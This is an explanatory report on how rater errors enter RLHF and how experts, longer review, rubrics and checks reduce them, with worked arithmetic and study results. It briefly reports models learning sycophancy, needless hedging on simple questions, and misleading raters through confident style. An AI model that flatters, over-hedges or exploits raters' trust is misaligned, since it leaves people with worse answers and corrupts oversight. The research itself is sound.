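# Expert raters, longer review, rubrics and required checks as protection against human rating errors in AI training

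## How ratings train a model and how raters err

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly the language models behind chatbots, to produce outputs that people rate highly. A developer pays people, called raters, to judge the system's outputs, and training then makes the system produce more of the kinds of output they favored. Researchers developed the method for goals that are hard to specify, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is more helpful.

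A rater who approves a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it. To guard against such mistakes, developers and the labeling companies that supply them with raters can hire experts, screened for training or professional experience in the subject, instead of crowd raters, who come from a general online pool without that screening. They can also allow more time for each item, write a rubric (a list of criteria for scoring the output), supply fact-checking tools, or require checks such as a second review. Which of these is worth the money depends on the kind of mistake that raters make.

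AI models now supply much of the feedback that once came from people, and developers reward correctness directly where software can check an answer, as it can for many mathematics problems. According to Lambert, the remaining demand for human data is largely for new prompts and for work on the hardest tasks that models can attempt. A rater's mistakes on these tasks are harder for anyone else to notice.

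### From a comparison to a trained model

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern that later developers followed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they hired about 40 contractors and first trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate answers the contractors had written. A contractor then ranked four to nine outputs for the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Each pair becomes a preference label, which records which of the two outputs the contractor ranked higher for that prompt.

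In many rating interfaces, raters mark how strongly they prefer the winning output on a scale of five or eight points, but according to Lambert, developers usually discard the strength and keep only which output the rater preferred. A hesitant guess then counts as much as a firm judgment. The label also only compares the outputs on the screen, so if all of them are wrong, a rater who picks the least wrong one has made no mistake.

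The developer uses the labels to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score a rater would give. It assigns each output a number, r. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two outputs have equal scores, the predicted probability P that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one output leads by one point, its P is about 73%, and if it leads by two, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log P over all pairs, where P is the probability for the output that the rater chose.

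Suppose output A gives the right dose of a medicine in two plain sentences, output B gives a wrong dose in a confident, well-organized page, and the rater mistakenly picks B. The data now list B as the preferred output, and the formula has no term for the true dose. Training on this pair can reduce the reward model's loss only by raising B's score relative to A's. The model may learn to favor the wrong dose, or to favor confident, well-organized pages in general, which would spread the error to questions unrelated to medicine.

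In the last step, the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarizes this step as making preferred answers more probable and unfavorable ones less so. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts here without human labels, so a fault in the reward model can persist until someone collects new comparisons. They also added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which limits how far training can exploit the reward model's faults but doesn't identify them. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model on the pairs themselves, so a wrong label still does harm, but one step earlier.

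Raters' preferences may explain why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. When a user asked what would happen to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues had told their raters to reward humility about what one knows. They suspect that the raters came to favor hedging and that the reward model learned this preference, but they did not test this explanation.

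### Random and systematic error

Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, "for cost reasons". Asking several raters and taking the majority reduces random errors, which differ from rater to rater, but leaves in place systematic errors, which many raters make in the same direction.

Take three raters who judge outputs as right or wrong, each mistaken on 30% of items, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

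3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 21.6%

More raters drive this figure towards zero.

Now suppose that the three raters share a misconception that makes them all wrong on 20% of items, and that they err independently on 12.5% of the rest. Each is still wrong on 30% of items (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), so testing any one rater would give the same result as before. The three are unanimously wrong on the items the misconception covers, and the majority is wrong on 4.3% of the others, which gives an overall error rate of 23.4%. Adding more raters who share the misconception cannot bring that rate below 20%.

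| Raters voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 21.3% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 20.1% |

The two cases are hard to tell apart with only three raters. A developer who buys three ratings per item and sees a modest improvement could easily conclude that a few more ratings would remove the remaining errors.

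The same difference appears in the reward model, even when only one person rates each pair. If raters pick the wrong output at random in 30% of comparisons of some kind, the best-fitting gap in score favors the right output by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, which is less than it should be. If a misconception leads raters to pick the wrong output in 90% of such comparisons, the gap becomes about 2.2 points in favor of the wrong output, and further data from the same raters only confirm it. This arithmetic treats all these comparisons as interchangeable, which real ones are not. A developer can therefore overcome random error by collecting more ratings, but to counter a misconception it has to change what the raters know or what they do before they answer.

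### What misleads raters in the same direction

Raters make several well-known systematic errors that can pass into the finished model. Lambert lists prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer sways the rater too much, and sycophancy, in which raters favor answers that flatter users or agree with them. Raters also tend to favor long answers and certain kinds of formatting, though developers find these two biases easier to detect and correct during training.

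A confident tone is more worrying for factual accuracy, because it hides the errors that raters are meant to catch. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured this effect in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, with hidden instructions that made some outputs assertive and others cautious. Crowd raters marked each output for factual errors. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rate. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the smallest share of errors that the crowd could have missed, assuming every error it flagged was real.

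| Tone of the output | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowd raters | According to the researchers | Share of errors missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The assertive outputs contained the most errors, and the crowd found the fewest in them. The cautious outputs may really have been more accurate, since they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. These figures are rough because the sample was small, refusals were left out, and the experimenters supplied the "true" rates themselves. Still, their mistakes would have to be very large to close the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

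Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. Hosking and colleagues recruited native English speakers with perfect approval records, and in a related experiment these raters marked down answers written for a different prompt more than 97% of the time. The researchers told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the raters still missed most of the errors.

Raters also reported more factual errors in the misplaced answers, even though being under the wrong question doesn't make an answer less true and the instructions told raters to judge facts in absolute terms. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of quality and then find faults to match it. If so, raters would report nonexistent errors in answers that look bad, as well as miss real errors in answers that look good.

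The bias matters more because raters usually give facts little weight. When a separate group scored outputs from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it far less. Assertiveness rose with perceived quality (a correlation of 0.68), though the correlation doesn't show which caused the other. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, a model trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of perceived quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

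### Measuring how good raters are

To test whether a protection works, researchers compare raters' answers with gold labels, the answers they treat as correct. A rater's accuracy is the share of items on which the rater's answer matches the gold label. Gold labels come from people too, usually specialists or the researchers, so they can also be wrong.

A bad rater can still have high accuracy. If 80 of 100 outputs are correct, a rater who approves all of them without reading is 80% accurate. The same rater's false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs accepted as correct, is 100%. Because this rate measures the mistaken approvals that do harm in training, it is the first figure to look for in any study of rater error.

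Many projects have no gold labels and report inter-rater agreement instead: how often raters give the same judgment on the same item. Some of that agreement is luck. Two raters who each approve 90% of outputs at random will agree 82% of the time. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this by taking the agreement above chance as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

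The two random approvers score zero.

Even the corrected measure doesn't show whether raters are right. In the worked example above, two raters with independent errors agree on 58% of items, while two with the shared misconception agree on 82.5%, though each rater is wrong equally often. A labeling company that chose its teams by agreement alone would pick the pair with the misconception. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowd raters reached 0.64 on a chance-corrected measure for factual errors, which the researchers considered good, but crowd raters of the same kind were missing most of those errors. When raters flag few errors, much of their agreement comes from items that none of them flagged.

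The same caution applies to InstructGPT's figures. The contractors who had passed a screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time, but hardly anyone would drop the screening for that reason. The problem also affects reward models, because developers often test them against raters' choices. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of their own raters 72.4% of the time, and a model that also reproduced every rater's mistakes would score higher.

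### When there is no right answer

Some disagreement between raters is not error. Two people can read the same accurate answer and differ over whether it is too blunt, with no gold label to show who is right. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes cases by the raters' role. If raters stand in for the designers, for example by applying a company policy, the gold label is the answer the designers would give. If they give evidence about a fact, the gold label is the fact itself. In both cases agreement is a sensible measure, and majority voting has a rationale of the kind shown above. But raters may also serve as a sample of what a community thinks, or as its representatives with some authority to decide how a system should behave. In those cases a 60 to 40 split may be the finding itself, and a developer who treats the minority as mistaken discards what the ratings were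 meant to capture.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many disagreements between raters on questions without a gold label are not real differences of values. In their account, disagreement is mostly random error when raters understand the question in the same way, hold stable views about it, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. When those conditions don't hold, they distinguish four kinds of response. A rater may have no opinion and answer because the task demands it, or may form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. The measurement may fail, for example because the rater misreads the task. The fourth kind is the only one that expresses a genuine preference.

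Ghafouri and colleagues found raters who gave very different scores to the same or equivalent content. One rater scored an identical exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. The researchers also examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that 25 reflected no real opinion and only one reflected a genuine preference. They had picked these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions do not describe ratings in general.

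More importantly, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters in a dataset of harm ratings scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency that looks like random error in each rater can therefore shift the combined ratings in one direction, as a systematic error would. The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better, because a rater who calls nearly everything extremely harmful will look very consistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

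A single rating often mixes fact and taste. The rater who compared two answers about a medicine may have legitimately preferred B's tone but mistakenly overlooked its dose. An overall preference label combines both into one vote for B. Coyne recommends that developers split such judgments into separate dimensions, each with its own rules, so they can check the dose against a gold label and let the people who will read the answer judge its tone.

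## Expert raters compared with crowd raters

A pharmacist comparing two answers about a medicine may notice the wrong dose at once because she knows the usual range. A crowd rater sees two plausible numbers and has no particular reason to look up either one. The pharmacist also knows what to check, such as whether the dose suits a patient with weak kidneys, and she relies less on the prose to judge whether the answer is trustworthy. Hosking and colleagues suggested that training a knowledgeable group of raters would partly stop first impressions from influencing judgments of fact, but they did not test the idea.

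### What experts notice

In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji tested how easily fluent prose misleads raters. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions each, at lengths of about 50 or 100 words. Some versions were correct and others contained deliberate errors, so the researchers knew in advance which were wrong. One faulty answer recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress. The researchers recruited 377 crowd raters and 20 "experts" to pick the better of two answers. The experts held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The researchers converted the raters' choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other.

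The table, calculated from their ratings, gives the expected score of an accurate answer against a 100-word answer with several major factual errors. A tie counts as half a win.

| Accurate answer | Crowd raters | Expert raters |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 words | 59% | 83% |
| About 50 words | 42% | 69% |

Crowd raters preferred a long answer full of errors to a short correct one, while experts preferred the correct one. But even the experts rated a long answer with one minor error above a short answer with none. They judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. The questions needed no special knowledge, so the experts' advantage probably came from their education and care.

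Knowing what to check also matters, and people can learn it without a degree. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), nine raters tried to tell AI-written articles from human ones. The four who had never used language models for writing did about as well as chance, missing 43% of the AI articles and wrongly flagging 52.5% of the human ones. The five who often wrote with such models missed 7% and wrongly flagged 3.3%.

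The raters' explanations suggest why. Inexperienced raters took any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected human writers to make fewer grammatical mistakes than models, when they make more. Experienced raters looked for particular words that models overuse. More time would probably not have helped the inexperienced raters, because they were looking for the wrong signs.

### How projects choose their experts

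The word "expert" covers very different levels of screening. Wu and Aji accepted a master's degree in any subject. MultiPref, a dataset of preference labels, used people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain. OpenAI was stricter for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI models on professional work in 44 occupations. Applicants needed at least four years in the occupation and a strong résumé, then went through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. The experts averaged 14 years of experience, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the people who applied to write tasks.

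A degree shows that someone once learned a subject, and years of work suggest that they still use it, but neither shows that they are good at finding errors in someone else's answer. A quiz with known answers tests that skill directly, and selecting raters this way can include capable people who lack the required credentials.

### The same comparisons, rated by both groups

MultiPref allows a direct comparison of expert and crowd raters because both groups rated every item. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the dataset contains 10,461 comparisons between two outputs, each with two judgments from crowd raters and two from experts, drawn from a pool of 227 people. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used the dataset to measure how often the two groups disagree.

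The experts and the crowd chose opposite winners on between 2.5% and 29.8% of items, depending on the rule used to settle disagreements between two raters in the same group. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of items, including cases in which one chose a winner and the other called a tie.

Jha therefore relies mainly on the 2,885 items where the experts all agreed with each other and the crowd raters all agreed with each other, since these need no such rule. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these items, usually because one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 items.

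It is tempting to read the 9.2% as the effect of expertise, but ordinary inconsistency could produce much of it. Imagine four raters of identical skill who each pick the worse output at random on 18% of items and never call a tie. Split them into two pairs and keep only the items on which each pair agrees internally. The pairs will still name opposite winners on about 9% of them:

2 × 0.82² × 0.18² / (0.82² + 0.18²)² = 8.8%

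Isolating the effect of expertise would require knowing how often two pairs of experts contradict each other, but MultiPref has only one pair of experts per item. Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench, allows a rough comparison because its creators and a group of recruited experts rated some of the same items. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. The tasks and models differed from MultiPref's, but these two qualified groups contradicted each other almost as often as MultiPref's experts and crowd raters did.

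Despite this disagreement, the experts' labels and the crowd's labels rank MultiPref's six models in the same order. A ranking depends only on each model's average, and differences in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the groups name opposite winners in 100 of a model's 1,000 comparisons. If the experts favor the model in 55 of these and the crowd favors it in the other 45, its win rate differs by only one percentage point between the two sets of labels.

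In MultiPref, switching from expert to crowd labels changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points. One model was 11.1 points away from its neighbor in the ranking, so those two were unlikely to swap places, but another two were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. Jha estimates that at least one model would change position 28% of the time in a ranking of six, and 86% of the time in a ranking of ten spread evenly over the same range.

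The stable ranking is therefore weak evidence about individual labels, which reward models learn from. Jha suspects that reward models learn the differences between expert and crowd raters, but tested only AI judges, which are language models that do the rating themselves. Three AI judges agreed with the crowd's majority 4 to 7 points more often than with the experts' majority. A developer who reports that an AI judge "agrees with humans" should specify whether those humans were experts or crowd raters.

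Neither the 9.2% nor the unchanged ranking shows which group is right, because MultiPref has no gold labels and its overall preferences mix fact with taste. When a chemist and a crowd rater choose different answers to a chemistry question, the chemist may have caught an error or may prefer a more technical style. Telling which explanation is correct requires tasks with some independent standard.

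### Whether time and web access can replace knowledge

For GPQA, Rein and colleagues (2023) collected 448 multiple-choice questions from experts in biology, physics and chemistry, who tried to write questions that a web search would not answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts reached 34% accuracy, although they spent more than 30 minutes on average and could use the web freely. People who held or were pursuing a PhD in the field reached 65%, or 74% after the researchers discounted problems that the experts identified in hindsight.

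Each question has four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. If people who don't know an answer choose at random, the share of questions they really solved is:

(accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

This gives about 12% for the non-experts and 53% for the experts. On questions like these, training in the subject helps far more than half an hour with a search engine.

The question writers aimed for this outcome, so searching may still be useful for ordinary factual claims. The participants also answered questions instead of rating a model's answers. Having a finished solution to check may make a rater's job easier, but a persuasive wrong solution could make it harder.

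A single expert who gets a third of the questions wrong cannot supply gold labels for them. GPQA Diamond, a harder subset that developers often use to test models, keeps only the 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This rule makes the answers more trustworthy, but it also selects for a gap between experts and non-experts, so the full set gives a fairer measure of what expertise adds.

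### Professional translators

Machine translation researchers have long used crowd raters to compare systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) checked this practice by having professional translators and crowd raters score the same news translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). For each pair of languages, the raters saw ten versions of the text, some by people and some by machines, without being told which. Six professional translators did the expert ratings, and there were 276 crowd raters for English to German and 70 for Chinese to English.

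| Translation | Crowd raters | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| English to German: best human version | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| English to German: human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| English to German: best machine version | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Chinese to English: best human version | 5.09 | 4.34 |
| Chinese to English: second human version | 5.03 | 4.29 |
| Chinese to English: best machine version | 5.11 | 4.03 |

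The professionals rated every human translation above every machine translation. The crowd scored the two kinds almost equally, and for translations from Chinese, it rated one machine's output above both human versions. Each score averages the ratings of more than 1,400 text segments, so most random mistakes should have cancelled out. The remaining error was systematic, so more crowd ratings would not have removed it.

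The human paraphrase in the table suggests one reason the two groups' rankings differ. Linguists wrote it by rewording an existing German translation as freely as they could. The professionals still ranked it above all the machine output, but the crowd ranked two machine translations above it. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd raters favor literal translations, which are easier to rate.

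Freitag and colleagues also had six other professionals for each language pair mark every error they found instead of giving an overall score. This group ranked the versions in nearly the same order, with the human translations even further ahead. The ranking still isn't a gold label, and professional translators might simply like the way their colleagues write. But taste is a less likely explanation here, since the raters had to point to specific faults.

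The professionals were much less consistent on individual segments, where the correlation between the overall scores and the error counts was only about 0.5. Among the six who marked errors in the Chinese to English translations, the strictest gave 1.8 times as many penalty points as the most lenient. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking would take 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. A developer who trains on single expert ratings has no such averaging to reduce the error in each label.

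### Where the crowd does as well

Crowd raters do better when they judge what a text expresses. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues studied comments on German political parties' TikTok accounts. They recruited eight proficient German speakers online and kept six after a qualifying test. The raters judged whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. An expert in the field then labeled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's labels.

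The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of comments (a kappa of 0.73). Agreement was 96.3% on comments where the crowd was unanimous and 71.8% where it was split. The expert also agreed with individual crowd raters more than those raters agreed with one another (an average kappa of 0.65 against 0.47). One would expect this pattern if the crowd's errors were mostly random and the majority vote cancelled many of them.

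Because the study used only one expert, it cannot show how often two experts would have agreed. Its crowd was also a group of screened raters whose votes were combined, which is much more reliable than one unscreened rater. The result supports using such a group for items like these, where a rater needs only good German, some familiarity with the country's politics and the comment itself.

An older experiment produced a similar result in a technical field. *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015) quizzed 168 online workers and had the 32 who passed identify relationships expressed in sentences from biomedical texts. The crowd's top answer matched the experts' on all 20 items where three experts had agreed. Average support for the crowd's top answer was 92% on those items but 50% on 40 items where only two of the three experts had agreed, so both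 groups disagreed more on the same sentences. The workers had to understand what a sentence claimed but not decide whether it was true, and the quiz had already removed four out of five candidates.

Screening may explain much of this success. Crowd workers did less well in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), where 165 Americans classified texts from existing research papers. They agreed with other human coders less than language models did, even though the researchers had disabled copying and pasting and checked for bots.

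### How much experts agree

Patwardhan and colleagues found that two expert graders of the same GDPval output agreed only 71% of the time, even though the project gave them about as good a chance to agree as a project can offer. The graders were experienced professionals who judged work from their own occupation, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, without being told whether a person or a model had made it. Each comparison took them more than an hour on average, and 109 minutes when they graded a task for the first time.

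This measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Two graders picking winners by coin toss would score 50%, so the professionals were less than halfway from chance to full agreement. Another group of experts reviewed cases that GPT-5 had lost to a human, and 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5's work.

Some of the disagreement reflects taste, since graders considered style and layout as well as accuracy. Agreement was also highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's, so experts will probably disagree more often as models improve.

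AI judges already come close to this level of agreement. OpenAI's automated grader matched human experts 66% of the time in GDPval (Patwardhan et al.), and the judge in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) matched them on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. The second sample is tiny, and a judge with similar overall agreement may not catch the same errors as an expert. The GDPval grader, which was based on GPT-5, was also less reliable on the work of capable OpenAI models.

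Experts in mental health agree even less. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI responses after extensive joint calibration. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The researchers conclude that the psychiatrists had different principles about what makes a response good. That may be right, but each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so the study could not measure how much of the disagreement came from individual psychiatrists scoring inconsistently.

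Whether hiring more experts would help depends on why they disagree. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) found that single experts' ratings of simulated counseling sessions were unreliable, with reliability estimates of 0.20 to 0.26 on most scales. The estimates for averaged ratings on those scales were much higher, at 0.79 to 0.84, but the researchers treat them only as descriptive summaries because the group of experts varied from session to session. Averaging several ratings gives a better label if experts disagree at random, but if they hold different views of good care, the average may be a compromise that none of them would defend.

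Asking a narrower question can help experts agree. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated the same 60 examples of emotional support on three qualities. They agreed well on how much a reply soothed the user (kappa of 0.80) but much less on how much it endorsed the user's view (0.40).

### Narrow expertise and capable models

Expertise is narrow. A psychiatrist who rates answers about tax law is, for practical purposes, a crowd rater. GDPval matched graders to their own occupations to address this, but a labeling company loses the benefit of expert raters if it assigns them work outside their fields or forbids them to skip unfamiliar subjects.

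Experts can also lose their advantage as the models change. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared literary passages by people and by AI models. When the models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, with odds of nearly eight to one on quality, while the general readers favored the AI writing.

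*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found that giving models extra training on a particular author's books shrank the gap between experts and lay readers on writing quality from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points, mostly because the experts became more favourable to the AI text. The researchers suggest that the training removed clichés and awkward phrases that experts had used to recognize AI writing. If so, the experts' earlier verdicts rested partly on signs that a developer can train away, and it is unclear how much the writing improved.

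Models have also approached the level of their graders on professional tasks. In GDPval, graders judged 47.6% of the outputs of Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model since replaced by newer ones, to be at least as good as the human expert's. When a model's answer differs from her own, an expert rater can no longer assume that hers is better and has to work out which is wrong.

### Which items repay the cost of an expert

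Experts are most valuable when an item has a right answer or a clear professional standard, and a rater can't get the necessary knowledge from the text or a quick search. Examples include graduate-level science, non-literal translations and probably medicine doses. Experts are even more useful when a wrong answer is likely to be long and well written, since such answers mislead crowd raters most easily. For items that mainly require careful reading, several screened crowd raters may do about as well as experts. On questions of taste, hiring experts changes whose taste the model learns, so a developer should choose raters who resemble the intended readers.

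Crowd disagreement can help decide which items an expert should see, but only for some tasks. In the hate-speech study by Hakimi and colleagues, the expert disagreed with the majority on 14 comments, 11 of which had split the crowd. Sending the expert only the comments that split the crowd would have caught those 11 with about a third of the work.

Sending experts only the items that crowd raters disagree on is risky for factual errors, because crowd raters who share a misconception will agree with one another and the item will never reach an expert. Choosing items by how closely matched the competing models are doesn't help either. Jha found that experts and crowd raters in MultiPref differed on about half the items, whether the two models were similar in quality or far apart. A developer can better decide which items need experts by considering the subject of the prompt and whether a crowd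 rater could recognize a wrong answer.

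## Longer review time

A crowd rater who doesn't know the usual dose of a medicine can look it up if she has a few minutes and thinks to do so. More time per item is the simplest protection to arrange because the developer can keep the same raters and interface. How much it helps depends on how raters use the time and whether they could find the error at all.

### What a rater can do with extra minutes

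A rater in a hurry reads the opening of an output and skims the rest. With more time, she can read all of it and notice that the last paragraph contradicts the first, or that the model ignored half of the request. Careful reading can catch these errors because the evidence is on the screen. It is much less effective against a false statement that fits the text around it.

The rater has to look outside the output to catch a false statement. She can search for a claim, or open a cited article to see whether it exists and supports the sentence. This exposes invented references and wrong dates, but checking each claim takes time, and a long answer may contain dozens. If the output is a program, she can run it to find crashes and wrong results on the inputs she tries, though she will miss bugs that appear only with unusual inputs.

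Extra time also lets a rater reconsider her first impression. Finding an error in the more confident of two answers gives her a reason to revise that impression, but merely rereading both may only make her surer of it.

### Why each extra minute adds less

A simple model describes how accuracy might rise with time:

p(t) = c − (c − s)e^(−t/k)

Here p(t) is the rater's accuracy after t minutes, s is her accuracy at first glance, and c is the highest accuracy she can reach with her knowledge and tools, however long she works. She closes about 63% of the gap between s and c in the first k minutes, so a smaller k means faster improvement.

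Suppose a rater choosing between two outputs starts by guessing at random, so s = 50%, and k = 5 minutes. The table shows her accuracy with a ceiling of 80% and with a ceiling of 90%, which better tools or training might make possible. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

| Time on the item | Accuracy, ceiling 80% | Accuracy, ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 50.0% | 50.0% |
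| 3 minutes | 63.5% | 68.0% |
| 10 minutes | 75.9% | 84.6% |
| 30 minutes | 79.9% | 89.9% |

With the lower ceiling, the first three minutes add 4.5 percentage points each, while the last twenty add 0.2 points each. Raising the ceiling improves accuracy more than any amount of extra review time, because after seven minutes the rater with the higher ceiling is already more accurate than the other rater can become, however long the other rater takes.

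A developer with half an hour to spend on an item could also divide the time among three raters and take the majority answer. In this example, the majority of three raters working ten minutes each would be right 85.4% of the time if their errors were independent, compared with 79.9% for one rater working thirty minutes. If all three lacked the same piece of knowledge and so were wrong on the same 20% of items, the majority would be right 79.4% of the time, half a point less than the single rater.

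### The same questions with and without a time limit

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) ran the best direct test of longer review time in *QuALITY*, while building a benchmark for language models. They paid writers to compose four-option questions about stories and articles of up to 6,000 words. Online raters who had passed a reading test then answered the questions with or without a time limit. Timed raters could study the question for as long as they liked, but then had 40 seconds to search the text and 5 more to answer. Untimed raters read the whole text and took as long as they needed to answer.

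| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 45 seconds, first round of the project | 39.5% |
| 45 seconds, all rounds | 48.2% |
| 45 seconds, last round | 58.4% |
| No limit, individual raters | 91.2% |
| No limit, majority of three new raters | 93.5% |

After the same correction for guessing as on GPQA, the timed raters solved about 31% of the questions and the untimed raters about 88%.

Some of this gap comes from the project's design. Writers earned a bonus for each valid question that most timed raters got wrong, which gave them a reason to write questions that are hard to answer by skimming. Untimed raters also earned more for a correct answer. The gold labels came mainly from the untimed raters, so the 91.2% partly measures their agreement with one another. The 93.5% is less circular because the three new raters had no part in setting the labels, but a misreading common among untimed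 readers would still count as correct.

These problems are unlikely to account for a gap of more than 40 points. Most timed raters had answered incorrectly on each of about half of the final questions, yet the new untimed raters got 89.1% of those questions right. The timed raters had mostly lacked time to find the answer, which required no special knowledge once they had read the text. On GPQA, by contrast, ample time and web access helped skilled non-experts little. In the model, the non-experts had a low ceiling, whereas the timed raters had too little time to approach their high one.

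The timed raters also improved by 19 points without more time. Pang and colleagues think the raters learned better ways to search the text. The project dismissed some weak raters along the way, which may explain part of the rise, but its writers were also getting feedback on how to make their questions harder. Training raters to look in the right places may therefore reduce the time they need.

Even with no time limit, raters took only about 50 to 60 minutes for a text and its 20 questions, or two and a half to three minutes per question, because they read each text only once. A developer can save time in the same way by giving one rater several outputs about the same document.

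Two conditions cannot show how results change between 45 seconds and an hour. Answering a question is also different from judging a fluent answer that argues for the wrong option.

### How quickly programmers should review code

Software companies have studied review speed for much longer than AI developers, because programmers routinely read each other's code for defects. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line when they had more than 200 lines to review at once. It recommends keeping each review below 200 to 400 lines. Reviewers who covered fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects than average, while 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour fell below the average.

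These figures count the defects that reviewers found, and nobody knew how many the code contained. Slow reviewers may have had worse code, which would slow them down and give them more to find. They may also have been more skilled. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, tried to separate such influences from the effect of pace. They studied two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work, and controlled for several other factors. Without such controls, researchers can easily credit slow review with improvements that came from a good programmer's habits.

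People who review their own work still miss many defects. According to *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), developers on similar training courses caught 53% of their design defects when they reviewed their designs. Although they knew the work well, they didn't come close to catching every defect, at least in the time they chose to spend. In AI training, code reviewers have missed bugs despite spending a median of about fifty minutes.

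### Time limits when AI is involved

Few if any experiments seem to have given raters different amounts of time to judge the same AI outputs and then checked their verdicts against gold labels. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, but did not vary these limits.

The closest recent experiment, reported in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), tested people's reasoning with and without a chatbot. The 393 participants acted as city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer over water pollution. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents of uneven quality and write an essay defending their decision. Some had a chatbot throughout, some only in the first or last third of the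 time, and some not at all.

| Measure | No chatbot, 10 min | No chatbot, 30 min | Chatbot throughout, 10 min | Chatbot throughout, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Documents' qualities rated correctly | 36.9% | 45.3% | 34.1% | 39.5% |
| Statements correctly judged true or false | 50.0% | 57.9% | 50.3% | 59.4% |

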